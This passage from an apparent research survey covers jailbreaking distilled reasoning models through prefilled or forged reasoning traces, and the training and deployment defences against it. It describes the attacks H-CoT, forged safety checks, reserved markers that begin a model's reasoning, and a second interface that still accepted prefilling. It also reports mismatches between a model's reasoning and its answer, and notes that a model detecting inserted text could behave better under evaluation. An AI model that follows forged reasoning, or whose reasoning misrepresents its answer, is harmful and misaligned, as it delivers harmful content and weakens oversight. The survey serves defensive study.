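| DeepMath-1.5B | The 1.5B student, then reinforcement learning | 88.0% | 74.6% |

Distilled models do not always recover less often than other models. Qwen3-8B recovered better than Qwen3-32B, one of its two possible teachers, and OpenThinker3-7B recovered better than QwQ-32B. Size may explain part of this, because Yang and colleagues found that larger models recovered worse from short irrelevant reasoning. This held for DeepSeek's students, the s1.1 models and EXAONE Deep, a family trained with reinforcement learning. Among 32B models, DeepSeek's student recovered only slightly worse than the two trained by reinforcement learning.

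Reinforcement learning after distillation has a clearer benefit. Two groups of developers applied it to DeepSeek's 1.5B student, and both models recovered far more often than the student. To test the effect themselves, Li and Goyal distilled small Qwen2.5 models using only correct solutions from AM-Thinking-32B, a strong mathematical model that recovers poorly. These students recovered less often than students of QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, although their ordinary accuracy was similar. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems closed this gap.

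A student can thus pick up its teacher's difficulty in recovering even when the traces it trains on contain no errors. Reinforcement learning after distillation doesn't guarantee recovery, since AM-Thinking-32B went through it and still recovered only 33.4% of the time in mathematics.

Recovery also depended on where the text was inserted, and was worst at the very start of the trace, before the model had restated the problem. When Li and Goyal kept the model's own first paragraph, average recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two of the models. Attackers who prefill a trace usually replace its beginning, which removes the restatement that seems to help models recover.

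Prompting a model to reconsider is a weaker remedy. When Yang and colleagues added such a prompt after the inserted reasoning, accuracy improved by 15 to 34 percentage points in cases where that reasoning was incorrect or was a complete solution to a slightly altered problem, but it still reached at most about half its normal level. A general instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference. The researchers also read 30 cases in which DeepSeek's distilled 70B model recovered from short irrelevant reasoning. In 16 of them, the model identified the mismatch within the trace. In another nine, it returned to the original question only in the answer, much as some models refuse only after writing a harmful trace.

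Recovery from an irrelevant calculation is easier to define than recovery from harmful reasoning, which may address the user's question exactly. The mathematical results therefore can't establish how often distilled models return to refusing. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, two of DeepSeek's distilled models remained sensitive to an unsafe beginning after ordinary reinforcement learning.

The Huawei study's results on harmful traces are similar to the results of the mathematics tests. Alibaba's distilled models returned to a safe answer about as often as Qwen3-32B or more, while DeepSeek's distilled model did so less often. Distillation by itself does not seem to make models worse at recovering. DeepSeek's distilled models are somewhat weak at it, more likely because of the teacher they copied and because they had no further training on their own mistakes.

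## Training students to recover from bad reasoning

DeepSeek trained its student models without the safety stage it used for their teacher, and several research groups have since tried to add one. The simplest method is to fine-tune the student further to imitate traces that recognise a harmful request and answers that refuse it. This can make a student much safer on ordinary prompts, but it gives the student little practice in recovering from bad reasoning. Newer methods therefore use reinforcement learning and start the student from a trace that has already gone wrong. Both approaches change the student's weights, unlike choosing the safest of several sampled responses.

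### Imitating safe traces

Two well-known training sets of this kind are SafeChain and STAR-1, which has 1,000 examples. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares several methods on DeepSeek's 7B student. Training on SafeChain cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 66.0% to 45.2%. SafePath, which focuses on making the start of the trace safe, cut it to 25.6%.

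Much of this benefit disappears when an attacker writes the start of the reasoning. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, began reasoning traces with unsafe text and judged the resulting answers. The 8B student from May 2025 gave safe answers 87.9% of the time before any extra training, 88.2% after STAR-1, 81.5% after SafePath and 80.8% after SafeChain. The 14B student's rate rose from 53.7% to 61.7% after SafePath and 63.6% after SafeChain, but fell to 47.3% after STAR-1. These results are consistent with training that mainly teaches a student how to begin its reasoning.

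The choice of examples also matters. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and collected R1's responses. They kept 1,000 responses that a classifier rated safe in both the reasoning trace and the answer, added 100 harmless examples, and fine-tuned three of DeepSeek's students and Qwen3-14B. They tested the models on 50 AdvBench requests. For the 7B student, the success rate of PAIR, an attack that repeatedly revises the request, fell only from 66% to 54%.

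That is a difference of six requests, which could be chance. The training helped more on plain requests, where the success rate fell from 60% to 20%, and on requests reworded to be persuasive, where it fell from 64% to 40%. Still, a student trained only on responses that passed a safety filter remained easy to jailbreak.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in R1's traces and identified five risky patterns. In some traces, R1 never recognised the danger. In others, it considered giving the harmful help, added harmful details while explaining the risk, or reached a conclusion that its answer contradicted. In the fifth pattern, which they call weak vacillation, R1 rejected the harmful core of the request but considered complying with its harmless parts, such as playing a character. The filter removed many examples of the other patterns, but the share of traces with weak vacillation rose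 from 33% to 66%.

To test whether this pattern mattered, the researchers trained the 7B student on three sets of 250 examples. Removing every risky pattern except weak vacillation worked no better than the filtered set. Removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. A harmless trace can therefore still teach a student to vacillate when responding to a jailbreak.

Discarding every risky example would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers changed the instructions they gave the teacher. They also tried short traces written by GPT-4o, traces that go through a fixed list of harm categories, and a stock refusal with an empty trace. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the plain, persuasive and PAIR tests.

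| Training examples | 7B student | 8B student | 32B student | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| R1's ordinary safe responses | 38.0% | 36.0% | 31.3% | 58.0% |
| R1 told to look for risks | 14.7% | 10.7% | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| R1 also told to refuse firmly and consistently | 6.7% | 6.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Short traces | 7.3% | 6.0% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| Category checklist | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
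| Refusal with empty trace | 63.3% | 34.7% | 26.7% | 1.3% |

Short traces and checklists worked about as well as longer reasoning, so a student does not seem to need long reasoning to refuse these requests. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of length, because GPT-4o wrote the short traces and R1 wrote the long ones. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the short traces, the 7B student's rate was 14.7%.

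Training on empty traces left the 7B student as vulnerable as before and cut the 32B student's accuracy on MATH500 from 92.2% to 52.2%. It made Qwen3-14B very safe but reduced its score on a programming test from 63.9% to 25.9%.

The harmless examples kept over-refusal down. Without them, the 7B student refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. With them, the version trained on firm refusals refused 6.7%, compared with 34.0% for a 7B student trained on STAR-1. But the 100 harmless examples were other questions from XSTest, which gave Zhang and colleagues' students an advantage on this test.

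Two other methods try to improve the training examples. Kim and colleagues (*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, 2026) use 1,000 examples that change the structure of the reasoning, which they consider the source of the danger. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers the student towards refusal and has it write its own safety traces, so that the examples resemble its normal output.

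### Using safety reasoning only when a request looks suspicious

Reasoning about safety before every answer slows a model down, which matters on phones and other small devices. In *EASE* (2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues trained three small chat models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, to reason about safety only when a request resembles a jailbreak. They used DeepSeek's 14B distilled model as the teacher.

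In the first phase, the small models learned from the teacher's policy-based safety traces, much as in Pathmanathan and Huang's study. In the second phase, the researchers ran the original models on 10,000 jailbreak prompts to find the kinds that succeeded. They then trained each model to reason about 1,500 of those prompts and to respond directly to 1,000 plain harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary ones.

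On WildJailbreak, the 1.5B model's attack success rate fell from 42.8% to 6.9%. The rate was 23.3% after training on refusals alone and 11.7% after training the model to reason every time. The models reasoned on about 80% of WildJailbreak prompts, less than 5% of StrongREJECT requests and none of the general tasks. On one commonsense test, the 1.5B model's responses shrank from 317 tokens to 31.

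The selective second phase saved computation but didn't make the 1.5B model safer. The model's attack success rate was 6.5% before this phase and 6.9% after. The advantage over reasoning every time probably comes from the choice of teacher, as Shi and colleagues suggest. In their comparison, the 14B model taught the 1.5B model better than the much larger R1 did, although a 7B teacher was too weak. The WildJailbreak result may also make the method look better than it is, because the second phase trained on prompts from the same collection.

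EASE depends on models that already refuse plain requests. Its three chat models complied with fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT requests before training. Most of DeepSeek's students began as base models and comply far more often, so a student trained to skip safety reasoning on plain requests would first need to learn to refuse them directly. Text inserted into the trace poses a different problem, because the request that comes with it can look too simple to trigger safety reasoning.

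### How RECAP trains on misleading seeds

Peng and colleagues designed RECAP after finding that 200 words of an unsafe student's reasoning could make a safer student give harmful answers. They wanted the student to practise leaving such reasoning during reinforcement learning. For each prompt, training proceeds as follows:

1. On half of the safety prompts, the researchers fix the first 500 words of the trace. A harmful request gets reasoning that leans towards helping, and a harmless one gets reasoning that leans towards refusing.
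2. The student continues the trace and writes an answer. It does this 16 times per prompt.
3. Automated judges score only the final answers. Harmful requests call for a safe answer and harmless ones for a helpful answer.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the better continuations and lowers it in the worse ones, leaving out the tokens of the seed.

The 5,000 training prompts consisted of 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems, which had no seeds. DeepSeek's 7B student generated the unsafe seeds. The same student generated the overcautious seeds after the researchers fine-tuned it on STAR-1's safety examples until it often refused harmless requests.

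RECAP uses an existing reinforcement learning method called DAPO. For each prompt, it maximises

(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28) Aᵢ], with t starting at t₀

Here i numbers the 16 responses, t numbers the tokens in each, and N is the total number of tokens that the student wrote. Aᵢ is response i's reward relative to its group, as in DeepSeek's method. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the token's probability under the updated student divided by its probability before the update. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio above 1.28 for good responses or below 0.8 for bad ones, which keeps each update small.

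The seed changes only the sum's starting point t₀, which is 1 for an ordinary prompt and ℓ + 1 after a seed of ℓ tokens. If the sum included the seed, a successful recovery would also reward the unsafe opening before it, and the student would learn to write such openings.

If only 4 of the 16 continuations recover from an unsafe seed, each recovery has an advantage (A) of 1.73, so training strongly reinforces it. Without seeds, a fairly safe student would seldom produce a mix of safe and unsafe responses. If it responds unsafely 1% of the time, all 16 responses will be safe in about 85% of groups, and DAPO discards those groups because their responses all get the same reward. If a seed raises the unsafe rate to 20%, only about 3% of groups will be all safe.

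A student trained only on unsafe seeds could learn to refuse whenever a trace has already begun, because refusing would be correct on every seeded prompt. The training mixture therefore also needs harmless requests seeded with overcautious reasoning, where the student must abandon the refusal and help.

### Results on the 8B and 14B students

Peng and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 8B Llama and 14B Qwen students. They report average gains of 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% in helpfulness. These gains are relative to DAPO on the same prompts without seeds, and equal about 10, 15 and 6 percentage points.

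The table's first four columns show safety scores, and the last two show helpfulness on harmless requests. Fortress is a set of 500 jailbreak prompts written by experts, with a harmless counterpart. "Imitation" means supervised fine-tuning on the same data as RECAP.

| Student and training | StrongREJECT, plain | StrongREJECT, seeded | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | Fortress, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
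| 8B, original | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 60.8 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| 8B, STAR-1 | 77.0 | 59.4 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 86.0 |
| 8B, SafeChain | 68.1 | 60.4 | 46.6 | 65.6 | 90.4 | 84.5 |
| 8B, imitation | 73.5 | 57.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| 8B, DAPO | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 68.9 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
| 8B, RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 86.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| 14B, original | 68.7 | 49.2 | 34.4 | 57.9 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
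| 14B, STAR-1 | 82.7 | 59.1 | 74.5 | 79.1 | 86.4 | 93.2 |
| 14B, SafeChain | 69.7 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 63.2 | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| 14B, imitation | 85.4 | 59.1 | 70.0 | 74.5 | 90.0 | 96.0 |
| 14B, DAPO | 99.0 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 67.9 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| 14B, RECAP | 99.0 | 98.1 | 91.7 | 80.2 | 96.8 | 97.6 |

Nearly all of RECAP's gain on direct requests comes from the seeded test, because DAPO alone already made both students very safe on plain StrongREJECT requests. The improvement on jailbreaks is more informative, since RECAP beat DAPO by 12 to 18 points on tests that contain no seeds. STAR-1 did almost as well as RECAP on Fortress with the 14B student, so imitation can compete on some prompts. But it does poorly when the trace begins with bad reasoning, where no imitation method exceeded 61%.

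RECAP's benefit for over-refusal depended on the student. DAPO made the 8B student refuse more of XSTest's harmless questions, and RECAP reversed the increase. The 14B student had hardly any over-refusal to correct.

Math performance did not decline. The next table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt for MATH500 and GSM8K, and the percentage solved at least once in 16 attempts for AIME 2024.

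| Training | 8B, MATH500 | 8B, GSM8K | 8B, AIME | 14B, MATH500 | 14B, GSM8K | 14B, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.0 | 90.3 | 70.0 | 86.4 | 95.2 | 86.7 |
| STAR-1 | 81.8 | 90.7 | 66.7 | 87.2 | 95.9 | 86.7 |
| SafeChain | 79.4 | 91.3 | 70.0 | 89.6 | 96.4 | 86.7 |
| Imitation | 81.9 | 91.3 | 63.3 | 89.6 | 95.9 | 83.3 |
| DAPO | 82.2 | 93.7 | 66.7 | 88.8 | 97.2 | 86.7 |
| RECAP | 83.6 | 93.7 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 97.8 | 86.7 |

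AIME has 30 problems, so a 3.3-point difference is a single problem. The small gains on the other two sets are unsurprising, since the training data included problems of the same kinds.

Human ratings support the safety results from GPT-4o, the main judge. Three people re-scored 250 responses and rated 92.8% of RECAP's as safe, compared with 82.0% of DAPO's. GPT-4o's figures were 93.6% and 82.4%.

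### Stronger attacks and the choice of seeds

Peng and colleagues designed two attacks to defeat RECAP. In the first, they replaced the student's entire trace. The 8B student's safety score was 98.1 with RECAP and 70.3 with DAPO, and the 14B student's was 96.5 with RECAP and 73.5 with DAPO. In the second, they let the student recover from a seed, then told it to start over and inserted the seed again. After three rounds, the score was 97.4 with RECAP and 69.7 with DAPO.

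RECAP was less successful against jailbreaks in the prompt that were not used in its training. When the researchers disguised requests as programming tasks, the 8B student trained with RECAP had safety scores of 78.9 to 84.8, compared with 51.9 to 63.1 for DAPO. The RECAP student scored 84.0 on requests rewritten as part of harmless scenarios and 88.1 on prompts with machine-optimised endings.

Further experiments varied the share of harmful prompts that were seeded and the length of the seeds. Seeding 25% to 100% of harmful prompts gave safer results than seeding none, but safety peaked at an intermediate share. When every harmful prompt had a seed, the student never practised starting a safe trace by itself. Larger shares also reduced helpfulness in this experiment, which seeded only the harmful prompts. Safety generally improved as seeds grew from 100 to 500 words, then fell at 700, perhaps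 because the student came to rely on the supplied text.

The seeds also have to be wrong. Training with safe seeds produced a less safe student than training without seeds, because the student could earn the reward by continuing the seed. This suggests that the benefit comes from practising recovery, not from extra reasoning text alone.

A fixed collection of seeds may cover only some of the ways a trace can go wrong. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) instead collects the student's own failures during training. When a classifier finds unsafe reasoning in a trace, the method cuts the trace at the first unsafe token and stores the beginning. The student later restarts from this stored beginning and gets a reward for a safe answer. New failures replace old ones, so the practice material changes as the student improves.

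The researchers report that their method led to better recovery than the methods they compared it with, including RECAP, and to stronger resistance to unfamiliar jailbreaks. Restarting from its own mistakes should help a student most when a jailbreak leads it to write the unsafe reasoning itself. It may help less when an attacker inserts reasoning that the student would rarely write, and RECAP's foreign seeds seem better suited to that case.

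### Rewarding the trace as well as the answer

RECAP scores only the final answer, so a student can earn a full reward by following an unsafe seed at length and then refusing. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues objected that this leaves the reasoning largely unsupervised. They call a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer "deceptive safety alignment", although their measure detects only the mismatch, not an intention to deceive.

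A trace counts as safe here if all of it is harmless, or if at least one sentence recognises the harm and turns away from helping. The mismatch rate is the share of responses in which the trace is safe and the answer unsafe, or the reverse. On StrongREJECT, seeding the trace raised this rate from 2.6% to 33.2% for the May 2025 8B student but hardly changed it for the 14B student, from 26.2% to 25.6%.

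Their own method, SARA, keeps RECAP's seeds but adds a reward for the trace. For a harmful request, the reward is

R = ½ × R_trace × R_aware + ½ × R_answer

R_trace and R_answer are a classifier's safety ratings from 0 to 1. R_aware measures how early the student recognises the harm and acts on it:

R_aware = 1 − k/N

where N is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the number before the first such sentence. If a 20-sentence trace has four sentences before it turns away from the request, R_aware is 0.8. With an R_trace of 0.9 and an R_answer of 1, the total is 0.86. A student that refuses in the answer without ever recognising the harm in its trace gets at most 0.5. Because the first two terms multiply, an early warning earns little if harmful instructions follow it.

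Zhou and colleagues trained both students with each method on 2,000 prompts. The first three result columns below cover seeded StrongREJECT requests. An "aware" trace contains a sentence that recognises the harm and turns away from it. The fourth column covers H-CoT, an attack by Kuo and colleagues that imitates a model's reasoning in the prompt. The last column covers harmless requests from a difficult over-refusal test.

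| Student and training | Aware traces | Safe answers | Trace and answer agree | Safe answers, H-CoT | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B (May 2025), original | 53.4% | 87.9% | 66.8% | 16.0% | 67.6% |
| 8B (May 2025), RECAP | 57.8% | 99.4% | 70.9% | 50.0% | 67.0% |
| 8B (May 2025), SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% | 85.3% | 52.0% | 91.2% |
| 14B, original | 32.9% | 53.7% | 74.4% | 16.0% | 97.8% |
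| 14B, RECAP | 70.9% | 99.0% | 80.5% | 56.0% | 99.6% |
| 14B, SARA | 77.0% | 95.9% | 84.7% | 56.0% | 96.8% |

The objection holds for the 8B student. After RECAP, 99.4% of its answers were safe, but the trace and answer disagreed in 29% of responses. SARA halved that share but made its answers slightly less safe. The difference was smaller for the 14B student. Agreement alone can mislead because a harmful trace followed by a harmful answer also counts as agreement, which is how the original 14B student could reach 74.4%.

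SARA's more elaborate reward may not be needed to make the student's answers agree with its reasoning traces. When the researchers rewarded the 8B student only for the overall safety of its trace, trace and answer agreed 84.4% of the time and 99.4% of answers were safe. The full reward mainly increased explicit recognition of harm, from 64.2% to 75.1%. The judge that scored harm recognition for the reward also measured this result, but SARA's advantages over RECAP were similar under two other judges.

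Rewarding the trace might teach the student to write sentences that score well with the judge without using them to reach its answer. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimisation pressure made traces less transparent. They find that SARA's traces and answers agree more often, but don't test whether the trace causes the refusal.

In November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, divided the reward further. They score whether the trace assesses safety, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether trace and answer agree, and whether a refusal offers useful alternatives. They also try to prevent safety training from damaging general reasoning. At each step, they compute the direction in which safety training would change the parameters, g, and the direction for reasoning tasks, h. If the two conflict (g · h < 0), they replace g with

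g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) h

which removes the conflicting part. With g = (−1, 2) and h = (1, 0), for example, the result is (0, 2). Sun and colleagues report improved safety without a loss of reasoning ability on models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The formula guarantees this only approximately and for small steps, so the experiments are the better evidence.

### Whether students learn to check their reasoning

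RECAP's training generalizes beyond the seeds it uses. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on seeds from a small Llama model, and it scored 99.7 on seeds from DeepSeek's 1.5B student, compared with 80.2 for DAPO. The gains on unseeded jailbreaks also support this. RECAP's students visibly reconsidered in 74.2% of WildJailbreak traces, compared with 43.9% for DAPO. After a seed, 69% of first reconsiderations came later than the first quarter of the student's own reasoning, so the student was not merely reacting to the end of the seed.

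But some of the resistance doesn't depend on the student checking its reasoning in the trace. When the researchers replaced the entire trace, leaving the student no room to reconsider there, it still refused almost every time. It had evidently learned to refuse in the answer regardless of what the trace contained. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that unsafe traces can precede safe answers. Such training protects the answer, but it makes the trace a less reliable guide to what the student will do.

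Seeds may also contribute less than RECAP's own results suggest. When Zhou and colleagues left them out of RECAP, the 8B student still answered 99.8% of seeded requests safely, and the 14B student answered 92.7% safely. Their test seeds were only about 100 tokens long, which may have made them easier to resist. With SARA, adding seeds also lowered the share of traces that recognised harm on ordinary prompts, from 89.0% to 72.8% for the 8B student and from 90.2% to 80.4% for the 14B student.

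H-CoT is a harder test of whether the skill generalizes than Zhou and colleagues' other seeded tests, which use seeds produced in the same way as the training seeds. H-CoT puts the foreign reasoning in the prompt, and that reasoning does not resemble the training seeds. RECAP and SARA roughly tripled the share of safe answers on H-CoT, but 44% to 50% of answers were still unsafe.

Every RECAP seed also leads toward the wrong response, so a student could do well on seeded prompts by reversing the reasoning at the start of its trace without checking it. One way to test for this is to seed a trained student with correct reasoning, which a student that checks should keep. Another test is to insert a wrong calculation into the student's trace on a mathematics problem. RECAP used no seeds on mathematics problems, so a student that had learned to check reasoning in general should also recover from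 these errors more often.

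## Protections at the point of use

A company that hosts a model can make it safer without retraining it, by restricting which parts of the token sequence customers may write and by checking the output before anyone reads it. The table shows what four such measures block.

| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing output and reasoning written by customers | Prefilled traces and answers | The user's prompt, and web pages or files the model reads |
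| Removing reserved markers from the user's text | Working copies of the markers that open a trace or an answer | Forged reasoning without markers, and any prefilling the interface allows |
| Screening supplied reasoning along with the prompt | Text recognised as harmful, wherever the customer puts it | Forgeries that look harmless, and harmful text the model writes itself |
| Checking the trace and answer with a classifier | Harmful output the classifier recognises, whatever caused it | All the points of entry, and harmful output the classifier misses |

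### Refusing text the model did not write

In 2026, OpenAI ignored prefilled output, while DeepSeek accepted it. Brůna and colleagues found that Google had removed prefilling from its main interface for Gemini 3 but still accepted it through a second interface, offered for compatibility with other software. A provider therefore has to block prefilling in every interface it offers.

The choice of interface can affect how often a model refuses harmful requests, even without an attack. Li and colleagues also sent plain AdvBench requests to DeepSeek V3.2 through a text-completion interface. The attack success rate was 40.6%, compared with 1.7% through the chat interface. Adding imitation reasoning raised the rate from 40.6% to 93.5%. Safety training mostly uses the chat format, which may explain why the model refused less often outside it.

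Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted prefilled answers, but Anthropic has removed prefilling from its newer models. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), an April update from Agno, which makes agent software. Prefilling can also return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

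Anthropic also restricts what customers can do with Claude's reasoning. It returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's program sends it back on the next turn so that the model can build on it. Anthropic's documentation page *Preserved thinking* describes how newer models tie this reasoning to the preceding conversation. If the customer has changed an earlier message, the service either rejects the request or drops the reasoning. In November, Anthropic began enforcing this check for all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. Reasoning from some models also works only in the account that produced it.

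These checks should make it hard for a customer to pass off invented reasoning as Claude's. They don't guarantee that Claude wrote the rest of the conversation, because Anthropic allows turns from another company's model as ordinary text. Enforcement can also depend on which provider serves the request. OpenRouter, an intermediary that gives access to many companies' models, says this is the case for Claude Fable 5.1.

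Preventing customers from prefilling the reasoning trace or the answer would protect a hosted distilled model less than it protects a model that refuses reliably. Most of DeepSeek's distilled models often comply with harmful requests that use no prefilling or other jailbreak.

### Removing markers and screening supplied text

If users could type a working marker, they could end their own message and begin the model's reasoning from an ordinary chat window. The provider can prevent this by removing reserved markers or converting them to ordinary text, and needs to do the same with web pages and files. This doesn't stop role confusion, which depends mainly on the style of the text.

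Brůna and colleagues recommend that providers screen supplied reasoning and answer openings as well as the prompt. They note that screening costs money and that attackers can target the screen, but they did not measure how many attacks it would catch. A forged safety check may contain nothing dangerous, only a conclusion that the request is allowed, so a screen should check it together with the request.

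xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast shows that an additional safety mechanism may leave some attacks open. Li and colleagues report that the service returned errors for harmful requests instead of relying only on the model to refuse. Imitation reasoning still raised the attack success rate from 2.5% to 7.3% on AdvBench and from 2.5% to 12.0% on XSTest. The results don't show how much of the remaining resistance came from the mechanism and how much from the model.

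Screening a reasoning trace can also cause false alarms, because a model may discuss a danger while deciding to refuse a request. Li and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-OSS-20B refused to explain how to spread fake news. Their classifier, Qwen3Guard, labelled the reasoning safe in roughly 80% of runs, controversial in 10% and unsafe in 10%. If a provider treated "controversial" and "unsafe" as alarms, a single run would wrongly flag this trace about 20% of the time. A majority vote of nine independent runs would reduce that to about 2%, but would need nine times as much computing. Having a general model briefly explain its verdict before giving a label also made the labels more consistent, but added a delay.

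### Checking the finished response

A classifier that reads the output can screen it without information about how the attack entered. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-Guard as a filter on the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. They used StrongREJECT requests, both plain and disguised by seven kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the share of responses judged safe.

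| Requests | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Variations on known jailbreak templates | 13.7% | 99.7% |
| Requests set in nested fiction | 52.4% | 97.8% |
| Requests reworded to be persuasive | 64.9% | 71.6% |
| Requests revised repeatedly against this model | 26.2% | 50.8% |
| Requests revised repeatedly against GPT-4o-mini | 35.1% | 46.3% |
| Average of plain requests and all seven jailbreaks | 50.1% | 78.1% |

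The filter stopped nearly all the template attacks but missed about half of the responses to repeatedly revised requests. These misses seem odd because Llama-Guard was both the filter and the judge. They probably occurred because the filter received the disguised request while the judge received the original. Average improvements were similar with two other judges, from 58% to 80% and from 65% to 87%.

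The filter hardly increased over-refusal. On three sets of harmless requests, the share the model answered fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. But the provider has to run a second model and wait for a complete answer before checking it. A filter also can't write a better response. Cao and colleagues trained a model for safety, and two language-model judges preferred its responses to the filtered system's in 82% and 83% of comparisons on requests about self-harm.

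If users can see a student model's reasoning trace, the provider needs to check the trace as well as the answer, because some traces contain harmful instructions even when the model refuses in its answer. If the trace is hidden, checking the answer may be enough to keep harmful material from the user. Hiding the trace also gives attackers fewer examples of the model's reasoning to imitate.

### Starting the trace with safety guidance

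A model's operator can also insert guidance into the reasoning trace as the model generates it. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) introduced this technique, called thinking intervention. A program monitors the trace for a chosen point, such as its beginning or a word that signals a change of direction, and adds a sentence there.

The researchers tested this on DeepSeek's 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen students with XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Without guidance, the students refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. One opening sentence that described the model as a helpful, respectful and honest assistant raised that rate by about 40 percentage points. Compliance with harmless requests fell by less than 2 points for the two larger students and by more for the 7B student.

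Guidance in the trace also added to the effect of guidance in the prompt. When the researchers combined guidance in the trace with a prompt that put safety before other goals, the 32B student refused about 75% of harmful requests and still answered about 95% of harmless ones. On SorryBench, the refusal rate was about 87% with a standard safety prompt and the inserted sentence together, nearly 20 points higher than with the prompt alone.

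Inserting the guidance at the start of the 32B student's trace worked better than inserting it in the middle or near the end. The researchers suggest that reasoning becomes harder to redirect once it has gone far in the wrong direction, which fits the evidence that these students often decide early to comply. Longer safety instructions produced more refusals, but also more over-refusal.

The XSTest requests contain no jailbreaks, so these results don't show whether the guidance would withstand forged reasoning. A separate test gives some evidence about instructions hidden in outside text. The 32B student ignored 34.8% of unrelated instructions embedded in the data it was given. Guidance in the trace raised this to 50.2%, and to 66.4% when the prompt also contained a reminder, which still let about a third through.

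Thinking intervention relies on the same sensitivity to inserted text that the attack exploits. The researchers warn that a public interface for editing the trace could help attackers get around safety training. A provider can avoid this by keeping that access to itself.

### Whether a model can notice altered output

If an interface does let someone insert or change text in a model's earlier output, the model might recognise that the text isn't its own. Wang and colleagues call this ability prefill awareness. Their test of harmless choices began with 1,527 questions, each worded in seven ways. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test, with 346 to 673 questions each.

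The researchers inserted the foreign text as reasoning, as the start of an answer or as a complete earlier answer, and scored detection by

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of altered outputs flagged + share of genuine outputs accepted)

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6%, compared with 50% for a model that always gives the same reply. It flagged about 35% of opposing reasoning and none of its own text. The three open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3, flagged almost nothing. None of the four is a distilled reasoning model, but the result gives little reason to expect that distilled models would notice text they did not write.

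A provider can help a model notice insertions by warning it in advance. When warned, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 24 to 28 percentage points more of the opposing insertions and moved away from the inserted choice 17 to 45 points more often. The warning also made the model more likely to abandon its own unaltered choice, which it did 12% of the time in the test with earlier answers, up from 1%.

Some of the detection may depend on how the experiment inserted the text. As in the study by Brůna and colleagues, the reasoning inserted into Claude's output was a labelled block in the visible answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged inserted reasoning, it cited unusual structure in 97% of cases, mostly the visible label. Foreign text in the real trace would not stand out in this way. For the other two kinds of insertion, the model most often cited a mismatch in style or a contradiction,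 and detection fell when the text imitated the model's own responses, as a good forgery does.

Models can also deny writing their own text. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for most of its successful solutions to a set of programming tasks. It did better in a more controlled test, where 14 models were given the same conversations and it had the highest score. Given one altered and one genuine turn, it would rank the altered one as more suspicious about 80% of the time.

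The main experiment used harmless preferences, so it can't show whether a warning would prevent jailbreaks. Better detection of inserted text would also complicate safety testing. Evaluators often prefill a model's output with bad behaviour to see whether the model continues it, and a model that detects the insertion may behave better in the test than it would after making the same mistake itself.

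### What open weights leave in place

Most distilled models have open weights, so whoever runs one can leave out every protection described above. A careful host protects its own customers, but an attacker can download the same model or find a less careful host.

The only remaining protection is the model's safety training, and users can remove that too. They can edit the weights to suppress refusals or train the model further on harmful answers. An attacker may not need to do this, because other people have already published models without refusals. Struppek and colleagues wrote most of their prefills with a public version of Gemma 3 27B that had its refusals removed. Cao and colleagues used another public uncensored model to write harmful answers for their training data.

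Some trained protections still rely on a provider to hide the reasoning trace. Cao and colleagues taught models to summarise their intended answer in the trace, check the summary against safety rules and only then respond. This raised the average share of safe responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 90.5%, against 78.1% for the filter. But the summary can contain harmful material, which anyone running the weights can read. Reinforcement learning that also rewarded safe summaries largely fixed this and raised the average share of safe responses to 99.3%.

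Protections outside the student model remain useful when the person running it is not the attacker. A company that uses a student as an agent has good reason to keep its filters on, and the author of a malicious web page can't switch them off.
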